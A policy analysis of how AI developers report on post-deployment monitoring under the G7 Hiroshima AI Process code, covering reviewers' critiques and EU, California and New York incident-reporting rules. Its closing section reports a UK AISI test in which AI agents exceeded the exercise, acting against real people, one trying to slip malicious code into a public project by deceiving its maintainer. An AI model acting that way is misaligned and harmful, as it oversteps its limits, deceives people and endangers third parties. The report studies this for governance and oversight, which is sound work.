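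Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows why the grading takes some work. Anthropic answered eight of the ten version 1 questions that bear on Action 2 only by naming sections of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Five of the ten answers refer to the same section, "Post-Deployment Monitoring". Anthropic answered "yes" to the question of whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. In the only answer with details of its own, on sharing incident information, Anthropic says it has signed an information-sharing agreement as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

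Nearly every answer in Anthropic's report is an assertion, but judging the company on the report alone is a little unfair because more evidence is available elsewhere. Anthropic publishes the rules of its bug bounty, which support its answer on incentives. On monitoring, it reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, so the total may include many people who only signed up from an unsupported country. The case reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* are better evidence that Anthropic watches for misuse and acts on it. Its answer on incident records stays in the lowest grade, because its search of old test records in July 2026 shows that it keeps test logs, but not that it keeps a log of incidents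 reported by users.

When a developer answers by link, the answer can also change after filing. The links in Anthropic's 2025 answers lead to its *Voluntary Commitments* page. By July 2026, that page described how the company complies with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that had not passed when Anthropic filed. Someone who follows the links now will therefore read a later answer than the one Anthropic filed in 2025. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its report should save a dated copy of every linked page.

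OpenAI's 2025 report gives more detail. Its answer on identifying risks describes assessments before deployment, red-teaming, and product-level measures "such as monitoring and enforcement", though most of this work takes place before release. As evidence on incentives, OpenAI can now point to the published scope of its *Safety Bug Bounty*, but the programme began eleven months after the 2025 report and can only support later reports.

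A long report isn't evidence of a good record either. Microsoft filed the longest report of the first round, and it also publishes its own yearly report. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has eight pages on reviewing release decisions and two on managing risks after release. A reader interested in Action 2 could read 60 pages about a company's AI governance and still learn little about what happens once a system is in use.

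The quickest way to judge a report in the version 2 format is to open the links in 3B and 4A, then read 2B for an example of a report that led to a fix and 23A for a description of the log. A developer that ticks the monitoring box in question 13 but gives no example in 2B has only asserted that it monitors. Outside reviews can help with what a report leaves out, because they don't depend on which questions the developer chose to answer fully. For a 2026 study by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles and websites to see how 13 model providers document the effects of their models, including how they report incidents (summarized in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026)).

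### What reviewers have made of the reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analyses the first 20 reports. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure, and that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate risks. These conclusions go further than the evidence, because the OECD had not verified the reports and a single round of them cannot show change over time.

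Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped to design the framework. They found that most answers were high-level and difficult to verify. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are still piloting. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the OECD's questions, many of which invited a yes by asking "Does your organization do X?" They also noticed that the companies under the most scrutiny, which have the most resources to write detailed answers, may give the least detail and send readers to documents they manage themselves. Anthropic's ten-page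 report fits this pattern.

The survey is the weakest part of the review. It drew 110 responses, researchers were the largest group, and about half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The results are useful for learning what readers want from the reports, but much less so for what the reporting companies do.

Defenders of the framework have three replies. One is that reporting is useful inside the company. Bogen and colleagues accept that it can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. This is plausible, especially for smaller organisations, but outsiders can't see this benefit, so they can't count it in a developer's favour.

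There is reason to doubt another defence of loose questions, that they bring in more organisations. The 19 newcomers of 2026 suggest that a more structured form can attract organisations too, although the French presidency's efforts may explain much of the growth. Even with loose questions, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework had filed a report as of the Brookings review.

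The most serious reply is an objection to ranking developers by their reports. Bogen and colleagues recount that researchers at the University of Tokyo met resistance when they interviewed 11 participating organisations and proposed scoring the reports. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's website about interviews with reporting companies, several participants argue that publishing even a modest report "should be celebrated rather than penalised". They have a point, because if readers ranked developers by the number of incidents they disclose, the most honest would come last, and developers would disclose fewer incidents in the next round. But the objection has little force if readers score how much of a developer's record they can check, rather than how good it looks. A developer that admits to forty incidents and documents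 the fixes would then do better than one that only ticks "yes". Celebrating every report equally also gives developers with modest reports no reason to improve them.

Some companies also want more comparability. Microsoft, which contributed to the task force that developed version 2, has argued that nobody can properly assess progress while each organisation measures it differently, according to IT Brief Australia.

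The amount of detail in a developer's report doesn't prove whether its practice is good or poor. Anthropic filed the shortest 2025 report of the big American developers, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits it with a comparatively detailed safety framework. The index also finds that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to actual practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The institute reached that finding by comparing leaders' public messages with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring after release.

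### Whether the OECD removes anyone

Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD may delist an organisation on any of four grounds:

- it is not based in an eligible country;
- it has not completed the questionnaire in over a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for a further submission;
- it acted in a way that is not in line with its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

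The last ground provides the arrangement's only penalty for a developer that reports one thing and does another. It is unlikely to have much effect, because OECD staff do not check the substance of reports. Somebody else would have to discover the mismatch, and the published rules do not explain how to bring a complaint or who would decide it.

The one-year rule is easier to test. Nine organisations that filed in 2025 had no 2026 report on the list by 30 November 2026: Abeja, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. All nine reports were more than a year old by then, and AI21's and West Lake's were 20 months old, but the OECD still listed them. All 24 organisations in the Brookings review were also still on the list a year later, again assuming that the unnamed 2025 entry is Google. There is no sign that the OECD has delisted anyone, though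 it may keep old reports online after withdrawing the brand. It may not intend to enforce the rule strictly. Under the pilot rules organisations "must" report every year, but in the launch announcement for version 2 the OECD only invites them to.

### Why a report does not show that the Code changed anything

Even a report full of evidence would show only what a developer does, and the developer might have done the same without the Code. Developers had often adopted or promised a practice before the Code existed, so the Code could not have prompted it. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the Code as a commitment related to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, alongside two later pledges made in Seoul. But Anthropic first published that policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 published the Code. Several companies had also promised the White House bounties or similar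 schemes before the Code existed.

The reporting process also makes it hard to tell whether the Code has changed what developers do. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide for organisations preparing a report, advises them to assume that their AI governance is already in place. The advice is sensible, but organisations that follow it will mostly report practices they already had. Organisations with little to show are also less likely to volunteer a report, so the published reports would look good even if the Code had no effect.

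Companies may also have reasons other than the Code for the practices they report. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, highlights how often companies in the OECD's analysis cite European Union legislation as shaping their approach to AI governance. A company that sets up incident reporting because a law requires it can describe the same system to the OECD as an example of applying the Code. Customers' demands and fear of bad publicity could also lead a company to set up such a system.

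Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had filed a report whether completing it had helped change their internal policies, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. They give no count of the answers in their discussion of benefits, and a yes would in any case be evidence about the reporting exercise rather than about Action 2.

Comparing a developer's 2025 and 2026 reports also will not establish whether the Code changed its practices, because the OECD changed the form in between. A developer that wrote nothing about root-cause analysis in 2025 and ticked the box for it in 2026 may only be responding to the new checkbox. Better evidence would be a dated change, such as a new reporting channel, together with internal records showing that the developer made it because of the Code. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD encourage companies to explain how and why their governance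 has changed over time, which would help.

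## How Action 2 connects to incident-reporting rules

Action 2 encourages developers to keep records of incidents, and Action 4 asks them to share information. Neither specifies which incidents to report, to whom or by when. Since the G7 published the Code, the OECD has produced a common form for incident reports, several developers have agreed to warn each other about some dangers, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that set reporting deadlines. The laws cover only severe events, so developers still don't have to report most of the incidents they log.

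### A common form for incident reports

The OECD published its common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It is a template for describing a single incident, whereas the OECD questionnaire on the Code covers a developer's general practices. Its 29 criteria cover what happened, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, and the AI system itself, including its industry, data, model and task. Countries can adopt the template and still make their own decisions about how to respond to reports. The European Commission wants its own approach to align with the OECD framework.

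A developer can also use the OECD template as a checklist for its own log, which would make its records easier to compare with other companies'. But the template doesn't cover how easily an attacker could repeat an attack, how many people know the method, or which other products share the flaw. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's website, uses the example of home security cameras to show why a security team needs this information. Publishing the fact that a camera fails to recognise some people's faces does little harm, but if people can make themselves invisible to the camera by changing their appearance, publishing the trick helps burglars.

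The post proposes either leaving security incidents out of the template or adding fields for them. Adding fields is better, because a developer often can't tell at first whether an incident is a security incident. In the invented data-leak case, the woman reported only that a stranger knew her travel dates, and engineers later traced this to an attack. A developer could keep one entry for such a case and restrict access to the technical details until it has a fix.

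### Warnings between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic helped to found, announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that could compromise AI safety or security;
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models, or manipulation of them;
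- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

This agreement is a practical way to carry out part of Action 4, and it also fits Action 2, which encourages working with others to fix problems. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's, so an early warning is valuable. But the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine would probably fall outside it. The institute also found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged, if any.

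### What the laws require

In the same comparison, from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek already had a legal duty to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities, although that duty was not designed for catastrophic risks. The main Western rules, as of December 2026, are these:

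| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
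| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
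| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident appears in the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*. An incident or malfunction has to lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
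- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an incident, but its threshold is higher for most harms. The exception is the item on fundamental rights, which doesn't include the word "serious". The list doesn't cover near misses.

Article 55 is the EU rule closest to Action 2, because it covers the largest general-purpose models. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the G7's Code, gives the details, and developers can sign it to help show they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories have to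 monitor media reports, research and incident databases, and give users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents. After the first report to the authorities, they send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep the documents for at least five years. A developer that does all this has also completed much of Action 2, but would still need to log smaller incidents and vulnerabilities.

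California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's amended law follows California's definitions closely but has a shorter deadline. Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office, so outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's channel there.

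### When Article 73 starts

Sources differ on when the duty for high-risk systems begins. The original date was 2 August 2026, which an online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still shows. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many rules on high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter.

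Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the duty as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates.

The later dates are probably right. The postponed sections include the test for whether a system is high-risk, so until they apply there is no legal basis for classifying a system that way. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems released before the new dates from the whole Act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Almost every high-risk system on the market today would qualify for that exemption, which covers the reporting duty in Article 73. If this reading is correct, some systems will never come under that duty. Systems for public authorities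 have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in autumn 2025. It had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed the new timetable in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company that sells AI in regulated products would be sensible to prepare for reporting now rather than wait for the final guidance.

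The scope of the EU rules is also uncertain. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future ones. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI had to file the report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so it may clarify the rules' scope.

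### Proposals for better reporting

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the literature and nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They identify seven choices for anyone designing a system:

- its policy goal;
- who submits and who receives reports;
- which types of incident it covers;
- whether harm must already have happened;
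- whether reporting is mandatory;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

Action 2 leaves nearly all of these choices to the developer. The new laws specify who reports to whom, but they mostly exclude near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes near misses among its criteria for judging reporting systems. It also checks whether official records show that anyone has received reports of specific incidents or handled them since 2024. This is useful because a government can easily set up a reporting channel that nobody uses.

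*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites earlier research to argue that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk by itself. Someone also has to work out the causes. In aviation, investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that without that separation, reporting "tends to be either suppressed by operators or politicised by regulators". The paper draws on a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to bring independent investigators into the EU system and to separate reporting from liability.

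The EU has done only a little to separate incident reporting from punishment. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. But under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office will receive reports about some high-risk systems and can also fine their providers. Those providers will know this when they decide whether a borderline incident counts as serious.

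Other proposals start with outside researchers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) recommend a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. They also recommend that developers run broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours. Both are more specific versions of the outside reporting in Action 2. Their third proposal is new. Shared infrastructure would pass each flaw report to every developer and other party it might affect. Researchers would not have to contact ten companies about a jailbreak that works on all their models, and the system could include companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. However, more people would know about a flaw before it was fixed, so the coordinator would have to limit early details to those who could help fix it.

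### Mandatory or voluntary

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that, when reporting is voluntary, only the companies that disclose incidents get bad publicity. Regulators who receive reports from many companies can also spot problems that no single developer would notice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of the reporting duty.

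Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that a legal duty needs a threshold, and that companies have little reason to report anything below it. US aviation addresses this with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator to collect confidential reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this system as a model and describes limited immunity from enforcement as a way to encourage voluntary reports. It also warns that processing reports takes resources, which is a good reason not to legally require companies to report every minor fault.

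Thresholds can also miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, a model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice might never cause a single event serious enough to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that current frameworks systematically fail to detect some incidents, and proposes monitoring ongoing harms against a set tolerance.

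The two approaches work best together, with a duty to report serious harm and a confidential, protected channel for near misses and smaller problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats the boundary between them as unresolved. The voluntary disclosures of summer 2026 are weak evidence that companies can be relied on to report voluntarily, because outsiders don't know how many incidents other developers did not disclose.

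### Would the data leak trigger a report?

In the invented case, an AI assistant sent the private details of ten known users to a stranger. The leak is an incident under the OECD's definition if it broke privacy law. It is not a critical safety incident in California or New York, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. Article 73 wouldn't apply, even after it takes effect, because an assistant that compares hotels and reads email is not normally a high-risk system.

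Article 55 is harder to rule out. If the company also developed the underlying model, and the model was large enough, the leak might count as a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. That would depend on whether the company had failed in its legal duties, which a leak alone doesn't prove. If the company had built its assistant on another developer's model, the reporting duty would fall on that developer, which might not know about the leak unless told.

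The clearest duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which isn't specific to AI. A company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A stranger who knows where someone lives and when she will be away could burgle her home, so a company with users in the EU should report this leak. It should not wait to finish searching its logs for other victims.

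### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

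AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The institute notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and then made the incident public on 4 August, a date that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms.

Whether this happened "after deployment" depends on what counts as the deployed system. Mythos 5 was available at the time, but only by invitation. AISI was testing it with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, and says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. These configurations may differ less from real use than that suggests, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited customers also get Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers in its public counterpart, Fable 5.

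The event is most accurately described as a near miss in a test of a deployed model. It was not an incident in the OECD's sense if AISI is right that no harm resulted, and it did not arise from a customer's use. Action 2 is still relevant because it also covers vulnerabilities and emerging risks. Once Anthropic knew what its model had done, it had good reason to check whether the model behaved the same way for invited customers. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and it could not be certain how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. If it did, the test is weaker evidence of how the model would behave for a customer.

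None of the four rules in the table clearly required a report. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. In California, deception that causes no harm counts only if the model deceives its own developer, and Mythos 5 targeted a stranger. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The public learned of the incident within a week because AISI chose to publish it, even though its own decision to allow internet access had contributed to it. A company that found the same behaviour in a private test could legally have logged it without telling anyone.
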